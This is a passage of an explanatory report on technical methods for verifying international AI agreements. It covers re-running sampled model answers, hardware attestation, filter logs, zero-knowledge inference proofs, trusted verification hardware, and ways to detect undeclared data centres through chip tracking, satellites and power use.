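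False alarms matter more when substitution is rare. If the company replaced 0.01% of its answers, the sample would contain about one substituted answer, which would be hard to notice among 100 false alarms. Exact matching produces no false alarms. It would have a 63% chance of catching at least one substituted answer in a day and a 99.9% chance in a week.

Re-running the answers takes little computing. Cankaya cites usage data with an average of about 6,000 tokens per request, including the prompt. For a model with 10¹¹ active parameters, 10,000 requests take 1.2×10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do in about eight hours. Imitating the chip on ordinary processors would take much longer. Scaling up Cankaya's figures suggests that at least 85 server processors would have to run all day.

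The harder requirement is a complete and accurate log. A company could send users one answer and record another. A verifier can look for this by asking questions from ordinary accounts and checking that the log contains the answers it received. The company also has to commit to each entry before it knows which entries the verifier will pick, for example by sending the verifier a hash of each entry when it is recorded.

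The verifier also needs the weights, which a company won't give to a rival's government. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes that the company record and hash the activations at the boundaries between blocks of layers. Protected hardware then recomputes one block at a time, so the customer can check the result without seeing the weights.

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for a reference copy or protected hardware. Song's system produces a proof that anyone can check on an ordinary processor, in about 10 milliseconds in one test. But a faster version of the system took 450 seconds on a GPU to make a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and Song has not yet proved that this version keeps all the secret information hidden. At the default setting, a company could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Lowering this to a tenth of the computation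 requires about 6.6 times as many samples, and the computation needed for the proof rises roughly in proportion. Song built the system as a lone independent researcher, and it is still far from frontier scale.

### Signed statements from the servers

With attestation, the server's hardware signs a statement containing a hash of the software and model it has loaded. The verifier compares this hash with the approved one, without re-running anything. This catches a wrong model, changed instructions or a missing filter on every server that attests, whereas re-running catches them only in the sample.

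The company needs chips with suitable security features and has to register a new hash for each approved update. Baker and colleagues warn that owners may have to replace chips that are not secure enough. At a large company, replacing them would cost far more than eight chip-hours a day. If the chips already have the features, attestation may be the cheapest method, because producing the signature takes almost no computing.

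Song objects that attestation only moves trust from the AI company to the chip maker. The verifier must rely on the chip maker's secret keys and built-in software, and must assume that attackers cannot read secrets from physical traces such as power use. Existing schemes also work only on particular chips, which do not include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Whether rival states could agree on hardware they both trust is a separate problem.

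A valid signature also covers only the machine that made it. A company could attest one server and answer users from another, unless users encrypt their requests so that only a key held by the attested server can decrypt them. Baker and colleagues add that even if a verifier knows which basic software a chip is running, the owner may disguise the program on top of it, or where that program keeps its model and data, a problem that remains unsolved.

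### Filters and internal models

A company can run exactly the approved weights with its safeguards switched off. Many filters are separate models that check requests before they reach the main model, or answers before they reach the user. Song's proofs don't cover these external classifiers unless the company makes a separate commitment to each one. Re-running and attestation have the same limitation, so the verifier needs an approved hash for every filter as well as for the main model.

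For each request, the log should record the version of the main model and its instructions, which filters ran, their scores, the blocking threshold and what happened next. The verifier can then re-run a filter on sampled requests. If the approved threshold is 0.5 and the filter scores a request 0.7, the log should show a block. If the company had quietly raised the threshold to 0.9, the request would have gone through, even though every hash still matched.

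Comparing the number of answers with the number of filter runs also helps. If the main model gave 10 million answers in a day and the filter ran 9.8 million times, 200,000 answers went unfiltered. The company may have a good reason, such as an approved exemption for biology researchers, but it should be able to list the exempt accounts. This comparison could have exposed Anthropic's failure to filter its contractors' conversations, if the totals included the contractors' traffic.

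The log matters more for internal deployment because outsiders can't send the model test questions. It would have to record when staff or AI agents first used each model, who or what started each job, which tools the model could use and whether the safeguards were on. To check Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, an auditor could find the first entry with the new model's hash and look at the purpose of each job in the following two weeks.

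A company could also leave internal jobs out of the log. The main check on this is compute accounting, because unlogged jobs still use chip-hours. Recording the traffic that enters and leaves a data centre would help less, because it would capture questions an employee sends from an office elsewhere, but an agent can work inside the cluster for days and send nothing out until it has finished.

### How long to keep the logs, and who can read them

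The company has to keep its logs at least until the verifier has drawn a sample and resolved any mismatches. If audits are quarterly, that means keeping them for more than three months. Investigating an incident may require older logs. OpenAI took at least 32 days to discover its system's access to the Australian Medicare portal, so a company that deleted logs after 30 days would have lost the record of how the incident began. The company also has to keep every version of the weights and software it has used, because nobody can re-run an old request without them.

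*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates the cost of storing a year of outgoing traffic from 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. If every token were sent in its own 200-byte package, the traffic would total about 1,260 petabytes. The disks to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Storing only the text, at four bytes per token, would reduce the total to about 25 petabytes.

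Privacy is a bigger obstacle than storage. In the same design, the company keeps the text and the verifier receives only hashes. When the verifier picks a hash, the company sends the corresponding record to a trusted cluster, which re-runs it and reports whether the result matches, so no inspector has to read the conversation.

The hashes could leak text if each covered too little of it. A model may have a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, so a verifier could hash them all and identify any single-token answer from its hash. With specialised chips, a verifier could guess meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. The proposal therefore recommends putting at least ten tokens in each package, or using one hash for a larger group of packages.

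This protects users from the verifier but not from the company, which still holds their conversations. Some customers pay for a service that keeps no data, and others may ask a company to delete what it has. If the company could delete any record before the verifier chose its sample, it could remove the incriminating ones. To prevent this, the verifier could draw and re-run a sample every day, and the company could then delete the text. For customers who allow no storage, attestation may be the only practical method.

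### Showing that a data centre only runs models

Two governments might agree to stop training at certain data centres but keep serving customers there. The verifier would have to confirm that the chips run declared models and do nothing else. Training creates new weights, so the verifier would begin with a fixed list of hashes of the declared models' weights and require notice before anyone brought in another model.

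Several kinds of evidence could then support each other. Inspectors can keep the connections between groups of chips slow enough to hinder large training runs. Re-running sampled answers shows that the outgoing text came from a listed model and how much computing the declared requests needed, which the verifier can compare with the chips' capacity.

The verifier could also check the chips' memory by having them fill all the space the declared model doesn't need with random-looking data, then asking for randomly chosen pieces at short notice. A chip that had stored something else there couldn't produce them in time. To rule out a hidden one-gigabyte model in a group of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each, the declared contents would have to account for all but 0.005% of the memory. Wiping the memory regularly would prevent undeclared results from building up.

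The checks have to be strict. By one rough estimate, any one of three measures would probably make training with current methods impractical: accounting for more than 95% of the computation, wiping the memory every few minutes, or reducing the unverified part of the output below 0.01%. Nobody has shown that a working data centre can meet these thresholds, and new training methods that need less communication could make them inadequate.

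Current re-running methods fall well short of the last target. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, they leave about 0.1 bits per token unverified, out of a theoretical maximum of about 17. That is 0.6%, or 60 times the target. For 200,000 chips at full capacity, the unverified data adds up to 40 megabits per second. Exact matching could in principle reduce that to almost nothing, which is the strongest reason to prefer it where states don't trust each other.

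Electrical measurements might provide separate evidence. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the current an Nvidia H200 drew during training, inference and non-AI work. In some recordings, researchers hid training within work declared as serving. A verifier would need similar data for other chips and for whole clusters, where many jobs run at once.

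A site that only runs models can still contribute to training elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts at tasks through inference, and those attempts are then used to update its weights. A ban on training at one site therefore has to cover how the site's outputs are used, or it restricts only the weight updates. Inference-only chips would have the same limitation.

### Models anyone can download

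When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up control over how people use them. Users can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, leave out the recommended filters and run it on their own computers. The developer has no logs of this use and can't attest to what runs on servers it doesn't own.

Checking whether a commercial host serves the model it advertises is comparatively easy, because anyone can obtain a reference copy. Karvonen and colleagues checked several companies that host Llama 3.1 8B by switching off random word choice and replaying the answers. They also cite tests of companies hosting the Chinese model Kimi K2, which found that the model's tool use at some companies was only 61–72% similar to that of a reference version.

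A signature on the original weights doesn't cover the quantized copies that many people download. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) found that converting the same weights on computers nobody had tampered with produced three different files, none of which matched the published copy. One software setting made the test conversions identical on the machines tested. With that setting, independent groups could repeat each conversion and publish the results in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed. Users would then know that their copy came from the original, but not that it was safe.

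Governments could require large hosts to keep logs and run approved filters, but someone with a private copy can ignore those rules. Pre-release tests of an open-weight model therefore have to cover what people could do with it after removing its safeguards. If those tests miss a dangerous ability, the developer can't withdraw the copies already downloaded.

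## Equipment that both sides can trust

Hashes, logs and re-runs are only as reliable as the machines that produce them. Under an international agreement, one side owns those machines and the other may have designed them. If the United States wants to verify what a Chinese data centre does with its Nvidia chips, American officials may worry that the operator has altered the chips to produce false records. Chinese officials may worry that Nvidia left a hidden way to read their models, and resolving either worry would not resolve the other.

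The evidence also contains secrets, so the verifier needs to be confident that a device's output is true, and the prover needs to be confident that the device reveals nothing else.

### Security features inside AI chips

Secure boot checks a chip's software when the chip starts. A small program that nobody can change checks the signature on the next program before running it, that program checks the one after it, and so on. If someone has altered any of them, the chip stops. Once the chip is running, confidential computing keeps the machine's owner from reading a customer's code and data, and lets the chip sign the statements used for attestation.

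Chip makers developed these features for cybersecurity, and some versions are already common, according to Baker and colleagues. A verifier could use them to get signed records of the code, models and data on each chip. Because the features work inside the chip, they could eventually have smaller margins of error than any outside measurement.

Companies are still working out how to use trusted equipment for AI. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a design that Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published in June 2025 and called "just a sketch". A security chip measures every stage of startup, and a separate server releases decryption keys only if the measurements match the expected values.

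An agreement between states would also expose these features to a different kind of attacker. Cloud customers mainly want protection from hackers and curious staff. Under a treaty, the suspected cheater owns the chip, keeps it for years and can open it in a laboratory. According to noze, Nvidia's paper on confidential computing for the H100 excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the system's protections.

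The verifier also has to trust the chip's designer, its factory and whoever holds the signing keys. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues of ways to check how a chip was designed and made. They concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. An attacker could hide a malicious block in a design bought from another company, change the chemical treatment of a few transistors, or swap a piece of silicon during packaging. Software updates cannot repair any of these.

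Baker and colleagues want researchers to develop open designs for the security features and a way to scan a finished chip and compare it with its design. The comparison should be easier for a small security chip than for a whole AI processor, which is one reason to put verification in separate, simpler devices. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites an assessment that regulatory controls built into AI chips are possible in principle but may take several years to develop and deploy.

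### Devices that read network traffic

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange intermediate results, so taps between them could capture much of the computation. A separate system would then check whether the declared work explains everything the taps recorded. Baker and colleagues list both this check and the design of suitable taps as unsolved problems.

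Taps can also go on the cables that connect a cluster to the outside world, as in the *Fingerprinting* design, which needs no processor that both sides trust. All traffic passes through a gateway, where the verifier's processor calculates hashes of the content and sends them out on a separate optical fibre. A passive splitter, an optical part with no processor to hack, directs some of that light to the prover. The prover can then recalculate the hashes and confirm that the verifier receives nothing else.

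The verifier's processor might still leak secrets by sending some hashes slightly early or late. The hashes therefore pass through a prover-controlled device that evens out their timing. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that this device has not changed the hashes.

A company could also hide information in the parts of a message's header that can hold any value. The gateway overwrites these parts with random numbers that neither side controls. To produce each number, each side picks a number and commits to it before seeing the other's. They then reveal both and combine them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. If one side picked 1011 and the other 0110, the result is 1101. As long as one side picked at random, the other can't control the result.

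The gateway can't detect hidden work whose results stay in the building, and it is useless if the operator has another way to get data out, so someone still has to guard the site against extra cables and radio transmitters. An operator could also hide data in the small unverified part of a model's answers. In the earlier example of 200,000 chips at full capacity, this could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

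So far this design exists only on paper and in a simulation that handled 39 megabits per second, about 2,600 times slower than a typical 100-gigabit data-centre link. Commercial equipment already does similar processing at full speed, so engineering work can probably close the gap.

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a programmable device, added to an AI chip inside a secure enclosure, that examines what the chip is doing. It could report only that the work complied, and it could also block forbidden work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) presents the device as a substitute for a trusted third party, because the major powers are unlikely to agree on an institution they would all trust with their secrets. The same hardware could enforce rules ranging from a limit on cluster size to the terms of a detailed treaty.

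This flexibility makes the device harder to trust. Both sides would have to accept its processor and software, and the enclosure would have to resist tampering by a highly motivated state. The strongest versions would also need new hardware around the chip. FlexHEGs are therefore further from use than gateways that only record hashes.

### Power meters and other sensors

Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as a chip's power use, which the verifier can compare with the declared work. A power meter never handles the model or the data, so an owner may accept it more readily than a tap. But a detailed recording can reveal what a chip is doing. A meter that reports once a minute exposes less than one that records thousands of times a second, but gives the verifier less evidence.

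The verifier has to trust the meter and rule out hidden power supplies. Ordinary electricity meters are mature technology, but Baker and colleagues list suitable sensors for chips, tamper-proof server enclosures and better predictions of power use as work still to be done. Because power readings alone don't identify a model, this approach probably also needs a trusted cluster where the verifier can re-run declared work.

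### A cluster that both sides have inspected

In the 2025 scheme from Harack and his co-authors at the Oxford Martin School, narrow-purpose hardware in ordinary data centres supports one mutually verified data centre, which runs the confidential checks. This division is sensible because the installed devices can be simple and the two sides can concentrate their inspections on the one site that handles secrets.

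The two sides could build this site together, perhaps on neutral ground. They might start by ordering more machines than they need and letting each side pick some at random to take apart. As in the earlier check for missing chips, a sample of 60 would probably expose a supplier that had altered 5% of the machines. This works against swapped machines, but not against a flaw that every machine shares and no inspector recognises.

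Securing the building can make up for some of this uncertainty. A flawed chip can leak a model only if it can send data out, so both sides would guard the site, block radio signals and allow a single monitored output cable. The *Fingerprinting* paper mentions a similar option, where the verifier replays work on hardware it doesn't trust and uses network taps to control what data leaves.

A flawed chip can report a false pass even when it is contained. To reduce that risk, each side could supply its own machines, and a result would count only if both sets produced it. The two sides could also slip in models that should fail, to confirm that the cluster fails them.

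Suppose a rule says that a model must score below 20% on a test of weapons knowledge. The check might run like this:

1. The developer loads the model in encrypted form, and the cluster confirms that its hash matches the one recorded where the model was in use.
2. The verifier loads its secret questions.
3. The cluster runs the test and compares the score with 20%.
4. It sends out a single bit, 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, which both sides read.
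5. The two sides wipe the machines together.

Even one-bit answers can reveal a lot if a verifier collects enough of them. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, so a verifier that could run any test might work out a rival's training settings. A thousand answers come to 125 bytes, which is far too little to reconstruct a 400-gigabyte model but could hold a short secret. The two sides would therefore have to limit both the kinds of test and the number of tests.

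The developer also can't tell what the secret questions are for. They might test whether the model has seen certain military documents. The verifier could commit to the questions with a hash and reveal them afterwards, but it would then have to write new ones for each test.

Harack and his co-authors think states could verify rules on data-centre computing "within a few years if serious efforts are made". They deliberately assumed difficult conditions: developers can train models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms improve rapidly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and treaties cover that work too. Most technical surprises should therefore not invalidate the estimate. It still depends on a large effort, which governments had not visibly begun by late 2026.

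### Proofs that need no trusted machine

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. The verifier relies on mathematics instead of the company's hardware. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes three building blocks. The company first commits to its model's weights with a short fingerprint, so that it can't change them later. It then proves that the additions and multiplications are correct, using a method called sumcheck. For other steps, it proves that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

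Sumcheck lets a verifier check a long sum without adding it up. Suppose the hidden numbers are 3, 5, 2 and 7, and the company claims that they total 17. It gives the totals of the two halves, 8 and 9, and the verifier confirms that these add up to 17. The two totals define the line 8 + x, which equals 8 at x = 0 and 9 at x = 1. The verifier picks a random x, say 4, where the line gives 12. The company now has to combine the two halves using the same x:

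(1 − 4) × (3, 5) + 4 × (2, 7) = (−1, 13).

These add up to 12, as they should, and only two numbers remain instead of four. If the company had claimed 18, it would have had to send a false line. Two different lines meet at one point at most, so with a random x from a huge range, the company would almost certainly start the next round with another false claim. In the last round, the verifier compares a single number with the fingerprint, which exposes the lie. Each round halves the list, so a sum of a million numbers takes about 20 rounds. Random numbers mixed into the messages prevent the messages from revealing the weights.

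Checking a proof takes little computation, but producing one takes a lot because the company has to account for every intermediate number. Xia and colleagues report that proving one small fine-tuning step of a seven-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The table compares four recent systems. FlashProve is a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents the system of the same name. VeriLoRA produces proofs for a kind of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model, and *zkLLMPoT* proves how well a trained model performs on inputs an auditor chooses.

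| System | What it proves | Parameters | Time to produce the proof | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Inference | 400 billion, about 17 billion active | About 110 tokens a second | 72–94 times |
| Sable | Inference | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 41–50 times |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds | About 1,000 times |
| zkLLMPoT | Performance after training | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | Not reported |

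The slowdowns for FlashProve and Sable are not directly comparable. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports FlashProve's slowdown relative to fast commercial-grade software on eight H100s, while Solberg measured Sable's against his own software. Still, progress on proving inference has been quick. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the model that FlashProve handles, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), while FlashProve would need about nine seconds.

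A 72-fold slowdown rules out proving every answer, but a company could prove a random 0.1% of them, which would add about 7% to the GPU time. Each FlashProve proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Among other uses, Anthropic suggests the proofs could help regulators who require companies to serve only approved models.

The proofs cover a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while companies normally serve models in floating point. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number model's top choices, and none matched at every token. A company would therefore have to serve the provable version to everyone, even if it proved only a few answers. In Solberg's tests, the provable version of a 32-billion-parameter model scored 81.8%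 on a general knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original.

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than many real conversations contain, and Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes might leak information about the weights. Sable handles up to 16,384 tokens but isn't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of its proofs together would reveal the weights. Solberg recommends Sable for auditing models whose weights are already public.

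Proving a whole training run is still far from practical. The earlier example, a training run of 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP, took 10,000 chips 69 days. At a slowdown of 1,000 times, proving it in the same period would take 10 million chips, about half of the frontier chips Epoch AI counted worldwide. Full training may take even more computation to prove than the fine-tuning VeriLoRA covers. zkLLMPoT avoids this problem because the computation it needs doesn't depend on the number of training steps, but proving that a model performs well doesn't show which data or how much compute went into it. Its figures also come from adding up tests of single operations, not from one complete proof.

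A valid proof ties one answer to one model, but it also can't show that other chips nearby aren't training a different model. States would still need compute accounting or network taps to check for that. Re-running training on a trusted cluster also takes far fewer resources than proving it was done correctly.

### Adding devices or replacing chips

Owners could add some network taps and sensors to their existing chips, but chips without adequate security features may need replacing. Replacing 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion, assuming a price of $30,000 each. *Fingerprinting* aims for a gateway that owners could add to existing sites with more than 100,000 chips, and estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

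New chips will spread without a replacement programme, because companies keep buying them. If the world's stock doubled every year, today's chips would make up only an eighth of it after three years, but about 20 million of them would remain unless their owners retired them. Governments that want verifiable chips by 2030 would have to get verification features into designs soon and use add-on devices for older chips.

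The pilots of 2026 are small. Two firms describe their work in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a system that combines network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s with the re-running method of Karvonen and colleagues. It is also working on power analysis and memory wiping. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has installed instruments on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team controls the test plan, attacks the equipment and publishes the results, including failures.

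Both firms have an interest in making the field look promising, and their account includes no results. Lucid's pilot is the more informative of the two because outsiders decide what to test, and a device that survives a determined attack is better evidence than one that works in a demonstration. Both pilots are much smaller than a frontier data centre.

There is little public information about funding. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development. The two firms give no funding figures for their own projects. Baker and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes, philanthropists and the US defence research agency DARPA could pay for research. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes a defence contract with Nvidia, which the government could compel the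 company to prioritise. This might produce secure chips faster, but a rival would have good reason to distrust chips developed under an American defence contract.

### Risks from the equipment itself

Verification devices give attackers new targets. The *Fingerprinting* gateway can sit where requests are already decrypted, so someone who took control of it could read users' conversations. A government could also use such devices to watch its own citizens or to learn what companies are working on. Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power. They would limit verification to large-scale computing, use technology that preserves confidentiality, and have both sides vet the taps and sensors extensively and restrict what these devices can do.

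Remote shut-off is a danger only with devices that can stop a computation, which a flexHEG could do and a passive splitter can't. If data centres used flexHEGs, a software bug, a stolen key or a hostile government might disable computing that hospitals and banks depend on. Baker and colleagues therefore advise caution with equipment that enforces rules as well as verifying compliance, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

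Suppose stopping a data centre takes any three of five keys. If thieves have an independent 5% chance of stealing each key, their chance of getting three is about 0.1%. But if two rival states hold two keys each and a neutral body holds the fifth, one state and the neutral body could shut down the other state's data centres. Requiring four keys would prevent this, because every shutdown would need at least one key from each state, but it would also let a state that broke the agreement veto its own shutdown.

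## Finding undeclared data centres

Network taps, power meters and trusted clusters give evidence only about sites the verifier already knows. A state with a secret data centre has a strong incentive to follow the rules at its declared ones, so it is as likely to pass checks there as an honest state. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a hidden site. If it then checks every declared chip for a year and finds nothing wrong, its estimate should still be 20%. Better checks at declared sites may even make a hidden site more attractive to a cheater.

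Hidden chips could be in an undeclared part of a known building. The IAEA checks the design of nuclear plants during construction to rule out secret rooms, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres. If the chips are at a separate undeclared site, the verifier has to search the whole country.

### Ten methods in three groups

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort ten methods by how much cooperation they need.

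| Cooperation needed | Methods | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| None from the suspected state | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | The state can try to conceal the evidence |
| Access to sites and staff | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | The state can refuse or restrict access |
| Agreed rules on chip design | Chip location tracking, and chips that report forbidden uses | Chips already in use lack the features |

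Arms controllers call the first group "national technical means". Governments have used these methods for decades and could start using them to find data centres at once. The second group includes challenge inspections, which a treaty member can demand at short notice, as under the chemical weapons treaty. The third group needs the most research, though Nvidia has already sold graphics cards with built-in software that could detect when they were being used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

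Wasil and colleagues classify whistleblowing as a method that needs no cooperation. Baker and colleagues agree that a verifier could run a whistleblowing programme alone, but the protections they consider most important, such as regular private meetings with staff, require the suspected state's consent.

### How large a hidden site would be

Suppose a state wants to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold, in 90 days. With chips as fast as an H100 and 40% utilisation, it needs

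10²⁶ / (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,000 chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip including the rest of the server. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating the size of data centres adds 14% for other computing equipment and then 20% to 40% for cooling and other losses, which brings the total to about 1.9 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI also estimates that a data centre typically costs $30 billion per gigawatt of total power.

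| Training run completed in 90 days | Chips | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 6 MW | $0.2 billion |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 60 MW | $1.8 billion |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | 600 MW | $18 billion |

Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 megawatt-hours, so a small smelter that makes 38,000 tonnes a year draws about 60 MW. A power reading alone would not distinguish it from a data centre that draws the same amount. The verifier would have to notice that the supposed smelter ships no aluminium. A 600 MW data centre could be mistaken for far fewer other facilities.

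The electricity needed for a given amount of computing is also falling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that chips' computing power per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a site built two years later could match the 60 MW site's computing power with about 23 MW.

### Following the chips

Chips are easier to count at the factory than anywhere else because few companies can make them. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area and number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Customs records then show where the chips went. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a public database that combines customs and production figures to estimate how many AI chips each country has.

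In Epoch AI's ownership data, 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace all but roughly a million of these, and they treat that remainder as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is loose, since a million chips could fill about thirty 60 MW sites. To rule out even one such site by counting chips, a verifier would have to trace all but 0.16% of the world's total.

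Chinese chip production is harder to observe, but a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits it. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. This limit helps a verifier estimate how many chips China could make, but not where they end up. Even 11% of Nvidia's output would be enough for many hidden sites.

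A factory's records can also list its customers accurately without showing who ends up with the chips. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, an online forum post, describes how Huawei used intermediaries to obtain the processors for its Ascend 910C chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, whose policy was not to sell to Huawei. The post estimates that Huawei had enough parts for 1.1 million chips. A forum post is weak evidence for the exact number, but even a tenth as many would matter to a verifier.

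Smugglers usually divert chips later in the supply chain. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes how advanced chips sold legally abroad have repeatedly ended up in China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* mentions a Singapore-based company that was under investigation for possible violations of US export controls. Nobody outside government can be sure how many chips have reached China this way. On November 17, 2026, the US Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

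Banks can help find hidden data centres because these sites are expensive. In the United States, banks already report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's financial crimes unit. Wasil and colleagues describe a case from the early 2010s in which one such report exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of over $100 million. Banks could also flag large, unexplained purchases of AI hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests looking for unusual chip rentals and hiring as well.

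### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location from the factory onwards. Owners can lie about where their chips are, so some proposals add a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Because no signal travels faster than light,

distance ≤ speed of light × delay / 2.

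Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a request to a chip and gets a signed reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds. The chip's owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so the check can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away. The check also assumes that nobody has extracted the chip's signing key.

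A chip that stops replying may be in a secret data centre, or it may be broken. Suppose a registry covers 10 million chips, and each year 1% stop replying because they fail or their owners retire them. That is 100,000 chips a year, enough for three of the 60 MW sites. Owners would therefore have to hand in failed and retired chips or let inspectors count them.

The United States is close to requiring some of this. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already contained the act. By December 4, according to Eastland,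 the last lawmaker who needed to approve the act had agreed to keep it in the final package. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. His account became more believable a few weeks later, when Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can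 track chips' locations for US government audits.

The bill's effect will depend on which method the Commerce Department chooses. The draft allowed facility inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips. A statement is only another declaration, and a smuggler would be willing to sign a false one.

Even strict tracking would not be enough for an agreement between countries. The bill covers chips sent abroad, so it wouldn't help China find an undeclared American site, and China would have little reason to trust tracking software from an American company. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Some Chinese companies rent computing power from foreign data centres, and the chips they use may be where the registry lists them.

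### What satellites and power meters can find

Epoch AI recognises AI data centres in satellite images by their outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. It then estimates the site's power from the cooling equipment. At a Google data centre in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Its estimates of the power used by computing equipment fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

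The method also works in countries that publish little. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s and 170 MW of power for computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* explains that an image from August 18, 2026 had coloured streaks where cooling fans were turning, which helped Epoch AI conclude that one of the buildings was operating.

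Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presented a database of 13 large American sites. By December 3, 2026, the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be from 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten's July figure was about 15% of chips, but the two measures may not be comparable.

No one was trying to hide these sites. Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from company announcements, news reports or other databases, and only then studies the images. It can miss sites below 100 MW, a range that includes the 60 MW site. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious fans outside. Epoch AI once misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The chance of finding a secret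 data centre is therefore probably lower than 46%.

Verifiers have time to find an undeclared data centre while it is being built. Large data centres take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build and put into operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). If each monthly review of satellite images has a 10% chance of recognising a suspicious site, the chance of finding it is 72% within a year and 99% within 3.6 years. These figures assume that the reviews are independent, but analysts may make the same mistake every month if the building looks like an ordinary warehouse.

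Infrared images can help find undeclared data centres because AI chips give off heat that is difficult to mask. But Wasil and colleagues warn that a state could build underground or hide the cooling. It could also generate its own electricity and stay off the public grid. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but that a verifier can't be fully confident that none exists.

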